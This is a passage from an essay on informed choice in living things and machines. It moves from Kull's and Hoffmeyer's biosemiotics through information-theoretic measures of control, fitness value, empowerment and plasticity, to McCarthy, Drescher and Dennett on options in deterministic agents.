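Kull says that choice requires a present moment, and also that the present emerges in semiosis, which he defines as choice. In a note to the animal essay, he leaves open whether the moment produces semiosis or semiosis produces the moment. If "the present" just means whatever stretch of time contains a choice, it does not explain how the organism chose.

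Kull's notion of the present could become more than a label if someone measured the present separately. He suggests that a shorter present tends to go with fewer options and simpler operations on them. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in 1864 that different organisms have moments of different lengths, and von Uexküll later studied the smallest units of time in several species. One could compare such measurements with the number of conflicting signs each species can handle. It would count against Kull if animals with very short moments coped just as well as the others. He notes that few people have done comparative research of this kind.

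Prediction would be a more direct test. Suppose a physiologist could predict every jump of the eye from the state of the brain just beforehand, even in new conflicts that no habit covered. It would then be hard to argue that the agent could have gone against its motivation. But Kull could always say that the behaviour had already become a code. To make his theory testable, he would have to specify in advance which behaviours are still choices.

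The 2023 paper takes a step towards this by proposing very simple cases to study. One is a single cell in which separate receptors control the same organ of movement. Another is the leaf of a plant such as a bean, where a joint at the base combines input from the left and right halves and turns the whole blade. If the angle of the leaf were always a fixed sum of the two inputs, the leaf would be behaving like the balance, not choosing. If the same leaf in the same light sometimes settled one way and sometimes the other, and then tended to repeat itself, Kull's description would fit better. But chance combined with memory would explain this behaviour equally well, and it is hard to think of a result that would favour arbitrary choice over that explanation.

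Kull knows that the theory is unfinished. He told Viana that semiotics still lacks a satisfactory general model of semiosis, and he wrote in an abstract for the Gathering in Biosemiotics (2025) that biology's acceptance of semiotics depends on making the concept clear. The stated aim of Bacigalupi's dissertation *A Biosemiotic Theory of Semiogenesis* (2026), which Kull co-supervised, is to build a testable hypothesis.

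### How much freedom: Hoffmeyer's answer

Kull's theory is mainly about whether an organism has a choice, while Jesper Hoffmeyer, a Danish molecular biologist and one of the founders of biosemiotics, was more interested in how much freedom it has. In *A Biosemiotic Approach to the Question of Meaning* (2010), he defines semiotic freedom as "a measure of the depth of meaning" that living systems communicate or interpret. An organism with more semiotic freedom can deal with more complicated messages.

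Some ground-nesting birds, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a fox comes near. The fox takes the clumsy movements to mean an easy catch and follows the bird away from the nest. Hoffmeyer points out that the fox may not be fooled. The trick works only if the fox interprets it in a certain way, whereas a push moves a stone without any interpretation.

Hoffmeyer thinks that semiotic freedom tends to grow in evolution because any regularity can become a sign for some organism. Early organisms used light-sensitive pigments to find light for photosynthesis. Organisms that fed on them came to use the same pigments to find where their prey gathered, so light became a sign of food for them. Each new habit of this kind is another regularity that other organisms can learn to read. Since foreseeing what others will do is usually an advantage, he expects selection to favour better interpreters.

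A gain in freedom at one level may require a loss at another. Bacteria freely pick up pieces of DNA from one another. Cells with a nucleus mostly lost this ability and pass their genes to their offspring instead, but they evolved bodies and behaviour with far more ways of signalling. Hoffmeyer sees this as a general pattern, in which limits on the simpler parts make a new kind of freedom possible for the whole.

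The argument makes it likely that some lineages will become better at interpreting signs, but it doesn't show that life in general does. Von Uexküll's tick responds to only a few signs and ignores nearly everything else, yet ticks are abundant. Life also began with simple organisms that interpreted about as little as possible, so even undirected change would have produced some that interpret more.

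Hoffmeyer nevertheless ranks whole groups, placing mammals above reptiles and fishes above invertebrates, and calls the trend obvious once one looks for it. He gives no measurements, and he says that semiotic freedom is hard to quantify exactly because natural laws do not fully determine the activity it refers to. He supports this idea of openness by citing Deborah Gordon's work on harvester ants in the American Southwest. Gordon found that an ant does not always respond in the same way to the same stimulus, and that events only change the probability that it will take up a certain task. This is good evidence against the view that ants are fixed responders. But an ant's internal state may differ from one occasion to the next, so the finding does not settle whether anything was undetermined.

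Animals can sometimes be ranked by semiotic freedom without numbers. If one animal can interpret every sign that another can, in all the same ways and more, it has more semiotic freedom on any reasonable view. Few real pairs are like this. For example, a bat gets information from echoes that mean nothing to a bee, but it can't interpret the bee's dances. It is also far from clear that a sardine, which is a vertebrate, interprets more than an octopus, which is an invertebrate.

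A 2002 glossary by Kull and two colleagues, quoted by Jarmużewski, defines semiotic freedom differently, as "a multiplicity of choice possibilities involved in a sign". The number of choices is not the same as depth, though it sounds easier to count. One animal might have ten trivial responses to a sound, while another has only two responses to a sound from which it learns who is calling and what they want. Which animal has more semiotic freedom depends on whether we count the responses or consider what each animal learns from the sound.

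## Choice as a flow of information

Hoffmeyer thought semiotic freedom was hard to quantify exactly, but information theory can quantify a narrower property, how closely an agent's action depends on its situation. On this view, a choice is informed to the degree that the action depends on the situation through a signal. The agent doesn't have to deliberate, face a conflict between rules or understand what the signal stands for.

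### How many bits the lamp carries

The mathematics goes back to the engineer Claude Shannon, who worked on the transmission of messages. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the field that now measures uncertainty by entropy. If *X* can take various values *x*, each with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

When the food is equally likely to be in either arm of the fork, each arm contributes ½ × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the food were always on the left, the entropy would be zero, because its location would be certain.

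Now the lamp points left. The food is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1, so the remaining entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bit

The result is the same when the lamp points right. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable when someone learns the other. If *C* is the direction of the lamp and *H*(*X*|*C*) is the average uncertainty about the food that remains once *C* is known, then

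*I*(*X*;*C*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bit

A lamp that is right nine times in ten carries only about half as much information as a perfect one. A lamp that is right six times in ten carries about 0.03 bit. A lamp that is always wrong carries a full bit, the same as a perfect one, since a creature could take its signal to mean the opposite.

Information passes through two links, from the food to the lamp and from the lamp to the turn. The lamp-follower's turn copies the lamp, so one full bit passes through the second link. The turn still shares only 0.53 bit with the location of the food, because the lamp is the creature's only connection to the food and shares no more than that itself. For the left-turner and the coin-tosser, no information passes through the second link. If someone rewired the lamp to point at random, no information would pass through the first link,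 and the lamp-follower's turn would still depend completely on the lamp but would be unrelated to where the food is.

A creature that ignores the lamp on one visit in four and tosses a coin instead eats 80 times in a hundred rather than 90. Its turn then shares about 0.28 bit of information with the food's location, so it has lost nearly half of the information but only a ninth of its meals. Much of the work on this view concerns how the amount of information relates to the number of meals.

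### What a controller gains by looking

Engineers distinguish a controller that acts without observing, like a hand brake, from one that adjusts its action to what it observes. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much the observing controller can gain. They take control to require narrowing the range of states in which a system may end up, so they measure it by the fall in the system's entropy. Let *X* be the state before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards, and *C* the reading that selects the action. Let *B* be the most entropy that any single action can remove blindly, from any starting distribution. Their theorem is

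*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*;*C*)

In words, each bit that a controller gains by looking allows it to remove at most one more bit of entropy than a blind controller could. A later and longer paper by the same two physicists, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that takes four steps:

1. Suppose the reading is *c*. The uncertainty about the state is now *H*(*X*|*c*). The controller takes the action that goes with *c*, just as a blind controller might have taken it, so it can remove at most *B* more. Hence *H*(*X*′|*c*) ≥ *H*(*X*|*c*) − *B*.
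2. Averaging over all the readings gives *H*(*X*′|*C*) ≥ *H*(*X*|*C*) − *B*.
3. Someone who doesn't know the reading is, on average, at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does. So *H*(*X*′) ≥ *H*(*X*′|*C*), and therefore *H*(*X*′) ≥ *H*(*X*|*C*) − *B*.
4. Subtracting both sides from *H*(*X*) gives *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) + *B*. The first two terms on the right are *I*(*X*;*C*), which completes the proof.

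Their main example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. The aim is to end at 0. If the two states are equally likely, a blind controller achieves nothing, because they are still equally likely after a flip, so *B* is zero. A controller with a perfect reading leaves 0 alone and flips 1, so the system always ends at 0. The entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, and the controller has used exactly 1 bit of information.

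If the reading is right nine times in ten, the system ends at 0 with probability 0.9 and at 1 with probability 0.1. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bit. This drop of 0.53 bit equals the mutual information, so this controller also reaches the limit. The fork has the same form if the state is whether the creature is facing the food. A creature that arrives facing left can keep facing left or turn, and the lamp provides its reading.

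The theorem allows for order that needs no information. If the controller also had a button that set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it could remove the whole bit blindly. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom in much the same way. Even if a system reliably reaches one outcome, we therefore can't infer that it is making informed choices unless we also know what it could have achieved blindly.

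An agent can also act on information and gain nothing from it. Suppose the food is on the left nine times in ten, and the lamp is still correct nine times in ten. The lamp now carries about 0.21 bit about the food. But when it points right, the food is equally likely to be in either arm, so turning right is never better than turning left. An agent that always turns left and one that follows the lamp each eat about nine times in ten.

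Touchette and Lloyd found a similar waste in controllers that can vary the size of an action. Suppose a creature has drifted off its path by a random distance, and its sense of that distance has an error as large as the typical drift. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the drift. If the creature moves back by the full distance it reads, the error in the reading replaces the drift, and the creature is no nearer the path on average. If it moves back by half the reading, it uses the same information to halve the variance of its position, which reduces the position's entropy by exactly half a bit.

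Looking repeatedly is also limited because only new information reduces the entropy over a series of control steps, as Cao and Feito (2012) point out in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*. In the earlier example, the smell of food was right six times in ten. It carries about 0.03 bit by itself, but only about 0.01 bit to a creature that has already seen the lamp. That 0.01 bit doesn't improve the creature's choice of arm, because the lamp is the better guide whenever the two signs disagree.

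### What a signal is worth to a lineage

The closest connection between entropy, measured in bits, and an animal's survival comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do, and can bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything and will double the money each time.

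Suppose the wire is right nine times in ten. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected winnings, but one error ruins the gambler, and the chance of having any money left after fifty bets is about one in two hundred. Kelly showed that betting a fixed fraction of one's capital, here 80 per cent, gives the fastest long-run growth. Each bet then multiplies the capital by 1.8 if the wire is right and by 0.2 if it is wrong. The typical growth factor per bet is 1.8^0.9 × 0.2^0.1 ≈ 1.445, and log₂ 1.445 is about 0.53, the number of bits the wire carries per bet.

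Organisms whose numbers multiply from one generation to the next are in a similar position. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) gives the example of desert plants that live for a single season. A seed that germinates in a drought year dies without reproducing, and every seed in the area has the same weather that year. These plants spread their risk by letting only some of their seeds germinate each year.

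A simple version has two equally likely kinds of year and two types of plant. A plant leaves three offspring if its type matches the year and none if it doesn't. A lineage that always produces the same type dies out in the first year of the wrong kind. Without information about the coming year, the best strategy is to produce both types equally. Half of the plants then match each year, so the lineage grows 1.5-fold a generation.

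Now suppose all the plants detect the same cue before they develop, and the cue is right nine times in ten. The best strategy is for 90 per cent of them to develop into the type the cue indicates and 10 per cent into the other. In a typical run of ten years, the lineage grows 3 × 0.9 = 2.7-fold in each of nine years and shrinks to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of its size in the other. Its long-run growth is 2.7^0.9 × 0.3^0.1 ≈ 2.17-fold a generation, compared with 3-fold with a perfect cue. After ten generations, a plant with no cue would have about 58 descendants, one with the 90 per cent cue about 2,300, and one with the perfect cue about 59,000.

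The exact link with information appears when we take logarithms. If *E* is the kind of year and *C* is the cue, then the best long-run growth is

without a cue: log₂ 3 − *H*(*E*)

with a cue: log₂ 3 − *H*(*E*|*C*)

The difference is *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E*|*C*), which is the mutual information between the cue and the year. Each bit of uncertainty about the year halves the growth rate, so each bit of information from the cue doubles it. The number of offspring cancels out, so the cue multiplies the growth rate by about 1.445 whether a matching plant leaves three offspring or three hundred.

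This changes how the blind creatures at the fork compare. The coin-tosser and the left-turner eat equally often, but if a wrong turn were fatal and the food lay on the same side for every creature in a generation, a lineage of left-turners would soon die out, while a lineage of coin-tossers would survive. A lineage can also use a signal that is useless to a single creature. When the food was usually on the left, the lamp's 0.21 bit could not improve one creature's turn, because a creature can take only one arm. A lineage can divide its members between the arms whenever the lamp points right, and so gain the full 0.21 bit in growth.

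The equality depends on strong assumptions, including that the lineage bets in the right proportions and that a mismatch is fatal. If the lineage treats the 90 per cent cue as 99 per cent reliable, its growth falls from about 2.17 to 1.88. If plants of the wrong type leave two offspring instead of none, the blind lineage grows 2.5-fold, and a lineage in which every plant follows the 90 per cent cue grows about 2.88-fold. The cue is then worth only about 0.20 bit, although it carries as much information as before. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues show that, in their model, mutual information is an upper limit on the value of a cue. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in an earlier paper also called *The fitness value of information*, found that when one type does well enough to be the best bet every year if there is no cue, the value of a cue depends on the payoffs and no longer follows the mutual information.

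The limit assumes that all the plants receive the same cue. If each plant has its own 90 per cent reliable reading, with independent errors, then every year about nine plants in ten match and a large lineage grows 2.7-fold. The reading is then worth log₂(2.7/1.5) ≈ 0.85 bit, more than the 0.53 bit it carries. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, proved that individual signals are always worth more on average than their mutual information. They attribute the gain to selection, which favours organisms that happened to get a better reading.

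Having information never harms an animal that can freely ignore it, but eyes and brains need energy. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues on these grounds that organisms should not always collect information. In the example with fatal mismatches, a sense organ for the shared cue benefits a lineage as long as it reduces the number of offspring by less than about 31 per cent. When mismatched plants leave two offspring, the threshold is about 13 per cent. Above these thresholds, natural selection would favour the lineage that chooses blindly.

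### Counting what an agent could do

So far the measures have concerned information that flows from a situation into an action. Information can also flow the other way, from an agent's actions to what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment. If *A* is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and *O* is what it observes afterwards, then

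empowerment = max *I*(*A*;*O*)

where the maximum ranges over every way of distributing its choices among the possible actions.

Suppose an agent stands where four corridors meet and can tell afterwards which one it has entered. If it took each corridor equally often, its action would carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits to its later observation. No other way of choosing gives more, so its empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that always takes the same corridor sends no information, but its empowerment is still 2 bits, because the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing, including those it never uses. Philippe Capdepuy, who extended the measure to agents that respond to what they observe, wrote of empowerment that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered".

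Empowerment therefore measures the options at a fork. The left-turner and the lamp-follower both have 1 bit. The left-turner would have none if someone walled up the right arm, and about 0.53 bit if it slipped into the wrong arm one time in ten. Empowerment depends on outcomes, not on how many movements the agent can make. If two of the four corridors led to places that looked identical, it would fall to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. It also depends on where the agent is. The research proposal *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) defines it for a given state and number of steps, so a creature that can't turn back has 1 bit at the fork and none once it is halfway down an arm.

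Empowerment doesn't depend on whether any of the outcomes is good. Four empty corridors give as many bits as four that lead to different foods. In Sharov's diagram, an agent's state became more valuable when the agent learned the way to a better state. Its empowerment would stay the same if the maximum already included that route. If the maximum were restricted to ways of acting that the agent's present memory allows, learning the route would increase its empowerment. The formula doesn't specify which ways of acting to include, so one still has to decide what the agent is able to do.

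### Plasticity and its mirror

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define a matching measure for the influence of observations on actions. They call it plasticity, a word that neuroscientists often use for changes in the connections between nerve cells. Here it concerns only behaviour. For a series of observations *O*₁, *O*₂, … and actions *A*₁, *A*₂, …, it is

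*I*(*O*₁;*A*₁) + *I*(*O*₁,*O*₂;*A*₂|*A*₁) + …

Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, beyond what the agent's earlier actions reveal. James Massey introduced this kind of sum in 1990 as "directed information", because ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't separate influence on an agent from influence by it. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any stretch of time, and they define an agent's plasticity relative to a set of environments as the largest value the agent reaches in any of them.

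The lamp-follower has 1 bit of plasticity per visit, because the lamp completely determines its turn. The left-turner and the coin-tosser have none. A creature that always goes against the lamp also has 1 bit, and so does one that follows a lamp pointing at random. Plasticity measures how much an agent responds to what it observes, even if the observation has nothing to do with its goals.

Plasticity can also be zero for an agent that uses a sign. Suppose the lamp points left, right, left, right in a fixed order. The lamp-follower still looks at it every time, but an observer who knows the order can predict each turn without seeing the lamp, so every term in the sum is zero. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. They accept that this may seem puzzling, and explain that such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent has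 no variation to respond to. If the set of environments also includes one with a random lamp, the lamp-follower's plasticity is 1 bit again. This repair is reasonable, but it means plasticity, like empowerment, can depend on things that never happen.

Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's actions are what Bob observes, so Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice. The proof is short because they define the agent and the environment in the same way, as rules that turn a history into a next signal, so swapping the two names leaves the mathematics unchanged. It follows that an agent can't be empowered in an environment that ignores its actions, however capable the agent is.

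The other result is that the two limit each other. The total information shared by a series of actions and a series of observations is the sum of the flow in each direction, and it can't exceed what the signals can carry. If every observation and every action has two possible values, the total averages at most about 1 bit per step. An agent whose own influence reaches that limit therefore can't be influenced by its environment.

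Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can receive a new bit at every step. In the rightmost room the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse can learn nothing from the light beyond the effects of its own actions. In the rooms between, the light switches partly in response to the lever and partly at random. The tension applies only within a given stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between learning and controlling.

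The tension applies to the information that actually flows from an agent's actions to its later observations, whereas empowerment is the maximum that could flow over all ways of acting. The lamp-follower always turns the way the lamp indicates. Someone who has seen the lamp can already predict the turn, so the turn carries no further information to what the agent observes next. The actual flow is therefore zero, although the maximum is 1 bit. The actual flow is also zero for any other agent whose observations completely determine its actions.

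Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, found the same pattern when they worked out how to maximise plasticity step by step. In their smallest test, with two states and two actions, the best policy ended with about 0.92 bit of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge into either a quiet room, where it could move as it liked, or a noisy room, where every action led to a random place. It went to the noisy room. An agent that seeks only plasticity will look for unpredictable surroundings, whether or not responding to them helps it. *Artificial Agency Program* accordingly describes plasticity as the pressure of the environment on an agent, and says only that a high value "can reflect" useful adaptation.

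### Bits without meaning

A biosemiotician might object that these measures leave out the signal's meaning to the agent, which is what makes a choice informed. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that knowing when the sun rises on Mars is as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth, but hardly any species on Earth has a use for it. In *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information*, Herrmann-Pillath (2021) traces the problem to the structure of Shannon's theory, which has a sender and a receiver, while Peirce's sign has three parts. Mutual information is a correlation between two systems that an outside observer measures, and neither system needs to be able to use it.

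Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer a reply within information theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to go on existing. To find it, they break the correlation between the system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and observe how much worse the system survives. They measure survival by how well the system stays within a narrow range of states, since a dead animal's matter spreads into many more states than a living one's.

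Rocks swapped between fields last just as long as before. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air also persists about as well. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where it is is more likely to starve if someone moves it to a random forest. The rocks and the hurricane may be correlated with their surroundings, but only the bird depends on that correlation to survive.

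The same test works at the fork. Someone could shuffle the lamp's readings between visits, so that the lamp still points left half the time but its direction is unrelated to where the food is.

| Creature | Bits from lamp to turn | Bits shared by turn and food | Meals in 100 visits | Meals after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Left-turner | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Lamp-follower | 1 | 0.53 | 90 | 50 |
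| Goes against the lamp | 1 | 0.53 | 10 | 50 |

The lamp-follower and the creature that goes against the lamp have the same number of bits in both columns, but the shuffling makes the first lose forty meals and the second gain forty. If survival depends on meals, the information has a positive value for the first creature and a negative value for the second. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar case, a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it.

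The method can also separate useful bits from useless ones. Suppose the lamp-follower also remembers the lamp's colour, which shows which of two equally likely workshops made the lamp. It then has about 1.53 bits of information about its surroundings. Shuffling the colours would not harm it, so only 0.53 bit is semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this proportion, about 35 per cent here, the system's semantic efficiency. They define the content of a state as the probabilities of different surroundings given that state, after scrambling has removed all the useless information. The trace of a lamp pointing left would then have the content "food on the left with probability 0.9".

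This is a serious answer to the objection, because it identifies which information matters without appealing to an interpreter's thoughts or to a goal that a scientist assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account also applies to a newly made organism, because it depends only on the system as it is now. Theories that derive meaning from natural selection can explain why a small black spot means a fly to a frog, since frogs that snapped at such spots ate more flies, but they don't apply to an organism without such a history.

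But survival is a narrow goal. Comparing tails does not help a peahen live longer, so shuffling the tails among the males might not affect her survival. The information in the tails would then count as meaningless to her, even though Sharov treats her comparison as a central case of informed choice. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures of viability, and one could use the number of descendants instead. *The Physics of Life* (2025) treats the growth value of a cue as a special kind of semantic information in this way. But then a scientist again chooses which goal counts, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

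The account of content also does not clearly allow for error. On one visit in twenty the lamp points left and the food is on the right. Sharov would say that the creature made a false move. But if the trace only meant that the food was *probably* on the left, it was not false on that visit. Herrmann-Pillath argues that one can translate Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach into Peirce's terms, with the function of a sign as the missing third part. His example is a rabbit that may mistake a snake for a mouse. For that to be a mistake, the sign has to stand for a snake and not for a probability of snakes, and a function such as escaping from predators seems better suited than a set of correlations to give the sign that meaning.

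### Where the first information came from

Another objection is that informed choice may depend on earlier blind choice. The lamp-follower's turn is informed, but the first lamp-follower had no information that the rule connecting the lamp with the turn was worth following. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and selective retention. An organism or a thinker produces trials without knowing which will succeed, and keeps those that do. Campbell accepted that animals have shortcuts, such as sight, which saves them from bumping into things, but he held that earlier blind trials had produced these shortcuts too.

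A creature at the fork could have one of four simple rules: always go left, always go right, follow the lamp, or go against it. Suppose mutation produces these rules blindly. In the version where a wrong turn is fatal and the whole generation faces the same lamp and the same food, a lineage that uses the 90 per cent lamp in the best way grows about 1.445 times as fast as the best lineage that ignores the lamp. If it starts as one creature in a million, it will typically catch up in numbers after about 38 generations, without anyone having to know in advance that the lamp was useful.

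Researchers can also measure this process in bits. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) define the information in a population as how far selection has shifted it from what would arise by chance. They prove a general limit on how much information can accumulate per generation. They also find that selection accumulates and maintains information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each place in the genome.

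Campbell's argument is convincing about origins, but it doesn't show that the resulting choices are blind. The lamp-follower's turn depends on the lamp today, however its ancestors acquired the rule. Trial and error isn't entirely blind either. The variation is blind, but which variants survive depends on the environment, and the lineage gains information only at that stage. If the survivors were a random sample of the trials, only luck could produce a lamp-follower, however many trials there were.

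His argument does limit informed choice. A creature that meets a new kind of signal, and has no inherited or learned rule for it, can at first only try something. Kull's creature was also in this position when the lamp and the smell first conflicted.

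## Untaken options in a deterministic agent

A creature in a new situation could work out where each arm would lead and take the better one, rather than finding everything out by trial. In *Free Will, Even for Robots*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) argued that a fully deterministic machine can do this and that it has real options it does not take. The paper's motto, "I can, but I won't," comes from a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy.

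### Cutting the wire

McCarthy first had to explain what "can" means in a deterministic world. He pictured the world as a set of simple machines that send each other signals. Each machine's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, he imagined disconnecting its outgoing wires and sending other signals along them. The machine can bring about a result if some series of signals on those wires would produce it, even if the machine was not going to send those signals.

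In his worked example, one machine is a counter that starts at 0 and at each step adds whatever two other machines send it. The first machine sends a 2 at the start and a 1 at every later step, and the second sends nothing. The counter goes straight to 2 and is never at 1. If the first machine had sent a 1 at the start, the counter would have gone to 1, so the first machine can put the counter at 1 but doesn't take that option. The second machine can't put the counter at 1, because the first machine's 2 takes the counter past 1 whatever the second machine sends, and the counter never goes down.

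At the fork, the wire to cut is the one between the creature's nerves and its legs. A right-turn signal sent to the legs would take the creature into the right arm, so that arm is an option for the lamp-follower even when the lamp points left, and for the left-turner every day. If someone walls off the right arm, no signal will take either creature into it, so it is no longer an option.

On this definition, what a creature can do depends on its place in the world, not on its character. McCarthy admitted that this is counterintuitive, but replied that we can draw the line between agent and world in different places. If we draw it at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it. If we draw it at the nerves that drive the muscles, the person can't jump over the building but can ride a unicycle without having learned. If we draw it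 deeper still, at an imagined "organ of will" that only makes decisions, the person can't dial the President's secret number, because they don't know it. We could keep narrowing "can" until it covers only what a person actually does, but then the word would be superfluous. McCarthy thought that several of these notions were useful and that none was the best.

Signs also affect what a creature can do. McCarthy gave two definitions of "can" for a machine that receives signals from outside. On the stricter one, the machine can reach a goal only if a single fixed series of outputs would get it there whatever signals arrive. On the looser one, the outputs may depend on the signals. If the lamp at the fork is always right, no fixed turn reaches the food every time, so on the stricter definition no creature can always reach it. On the looser definition every creature can, including the left-turner,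 because a creature that followed the lamp in its place would always reach the food.

Although McCarthy was not trying to console people who find determinism distressing, he pointed out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of freedom that some hope to get from quantum mechanics.

### Comparing before acting

The left-turner has two options but does not use that fact to decide what to do. According to McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, a machine that uses its options must list the actions open to it, work out the consequences of each, and then do the one whose consequences it prefers. Such a machine considers several possible futures and chooses among them by a deterministic rule.

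McCarthy's simplest example is "greedy John", who can take one action that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. John prefers more money to less. These facts imply that he will take the first action and that the second was also available to him. McCarthy's earlier paper adds that a machine can know this about itself. A program with a few logical rules can represent that an action is possible and that it won't take that action because another leads to something better. Knowing that one has options takes more structure than having them, and he thought useful robots would need both.

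By this standard, the lamp-follower doesn't exercise free will, because it reacts to the lamp without comparing anything. McCarthy made the same point about noughts and crosses. A program that looks ahead at the results of each move has free will in his sense, but one that looks up every position in a table does not, even if both play exactly the same moves. This standard is much stricter than Sharov's, for whom a stored response to a sign is enough for an informed choice.

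The computer scientist Gary Drescher draws the same contrast. ArtsJournal quotes a description of a "situation-action machine" as someone who keeps a list of rules in their wallet and, when a decision comes up, follows them without knowing why. A "choice machine" considers what would happen if it took each possible action, and chooses by how much it values the outcomes.

A choice machine at the fork would usually turn the way the lamp points, just as the lamp-follower does. But the two can act differently when conditions change. Suppose rain has turned the left arm to mud, and that for each of them food is worth 10 and crossing the mud is worth −9. The lamp points left. The choice machine calculates that going left is worth 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and going right is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it goes right. The lamp-follower still goes left, and would need a new rule to go right.

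In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher applied this to a virtual world in which a program fixes every event. An agent can move one way and get fruit or the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out both results and goes for the fruit. Drescher answers the objection that a predetermined outcome leaves no real choice by comparing the choice to adding up a list of numbers. The sum is also determined in advance, but the adding still takes place, and without it there would be no answer. He also notes that the agent avoids the cliff *because* it considered what would happen if it went there, so the untaken option helps explain the action it takes.

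Learning gives an agent another reason to consider such options. If a reward comes after a long series of actions, the agent has to find out which of them mattered. Rehn (2021) argues in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this means asking whether the reward would still have come if the agent had acted differently. Rehn thinks it is useful for an agent to picture itself as able to act differently, but that this picture is flawed under determinism. Drescher would presumably say the picture isn't flawed, since "if it went left, it would fall" is true in the virtual world whether or not the agent goes left.

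It is hard to tell from outside whether an animal compares consequences. McCarthy suggested testing apes with a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each set at random to one of two positions, and ends up with the ape or a rival. If an ape practises on 32 of the 64 possible arrangements and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it is probably following the bounces in its head. For a frog facing two flies, he would have accepted evidence from the brain, such as the taste area responding to each fly in turn before the tongue moved. He doubted that frogs compare consequences, and suspected that even apes almost never do.

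Comparing consequences isn't enough to show that the options are real, since a creature could carefully compare two arms without knowing that one had been walled up. McCarthy's test with the wire would reveal the wall. Together, the two papers describe an agent in a deterministic world that has several options, knows about them and uses that knowledge. They don't settle whether "can", in the sense of what would happen if a different signal went down the wire, is what people care about when they ask whether someone could have done otherwise.

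### What "could have" is about

The philosopher J. L. Austin once missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it under other conditions. But he added that further experiments might confirm his belief.

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, think this footnote is misleading. Any later putt is made on slightly different grass, with the golfer's muscles in a slightly different state. If only the exact conditions of the first putt counted, later putts would be no evidence of whether he could have holed it. They suggest that "Austin could have holed the putt" means that he holes it in at least one of a set of situations much like the actual one. The set mustn't be so wide that it includes situations in which Austin had taken years of lessons,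 because then even a hopeless golfer "could have" holed the putt. But they see no good reason to narrow it to situations identical to the actual one.

The fork shows why they may be right. In an exact replay of a morning when the lamp pointed left, a deterministic lamp-follower would go left again, but so would the left-turner and a creature too lame to turn right. Because the replay only repeats what each of them did, finding out what they are able to do requires a small change. If the lamp points right instead, the lamp-follower goes right and the lame creature still doesn't. In a passage that Miessler (2014) quotes, Dennett says this is true of cars as well as people. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour may be able to do 80, but not with the accelerator exactly where it is.

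Taylor and Dennett use chess programs as a larger example. A program's random-number generator may be deterministic, so that restarting the computer produces the same varied series of games. One can still learn from those games what the program is able to do. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* objects that a computer with a truly random source would not repeat the series. That is correct, but it is hard to see how the random source would make the program better able to find a good move.

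This account is weak because its answer depends on which set we choose. If we vary only the lamp, the left-turner never goes right, so it could not have done so. If we also allow small differences in its habits, perhaps it could have. McCarthy's test gives a definite yes for the left-turner, so the two accounts differ on a creature that is physically able to do something but never does it. Taylor and Dennett accept that their notion of similarity is vague, and say that thinking about what might have been is vague anyway.

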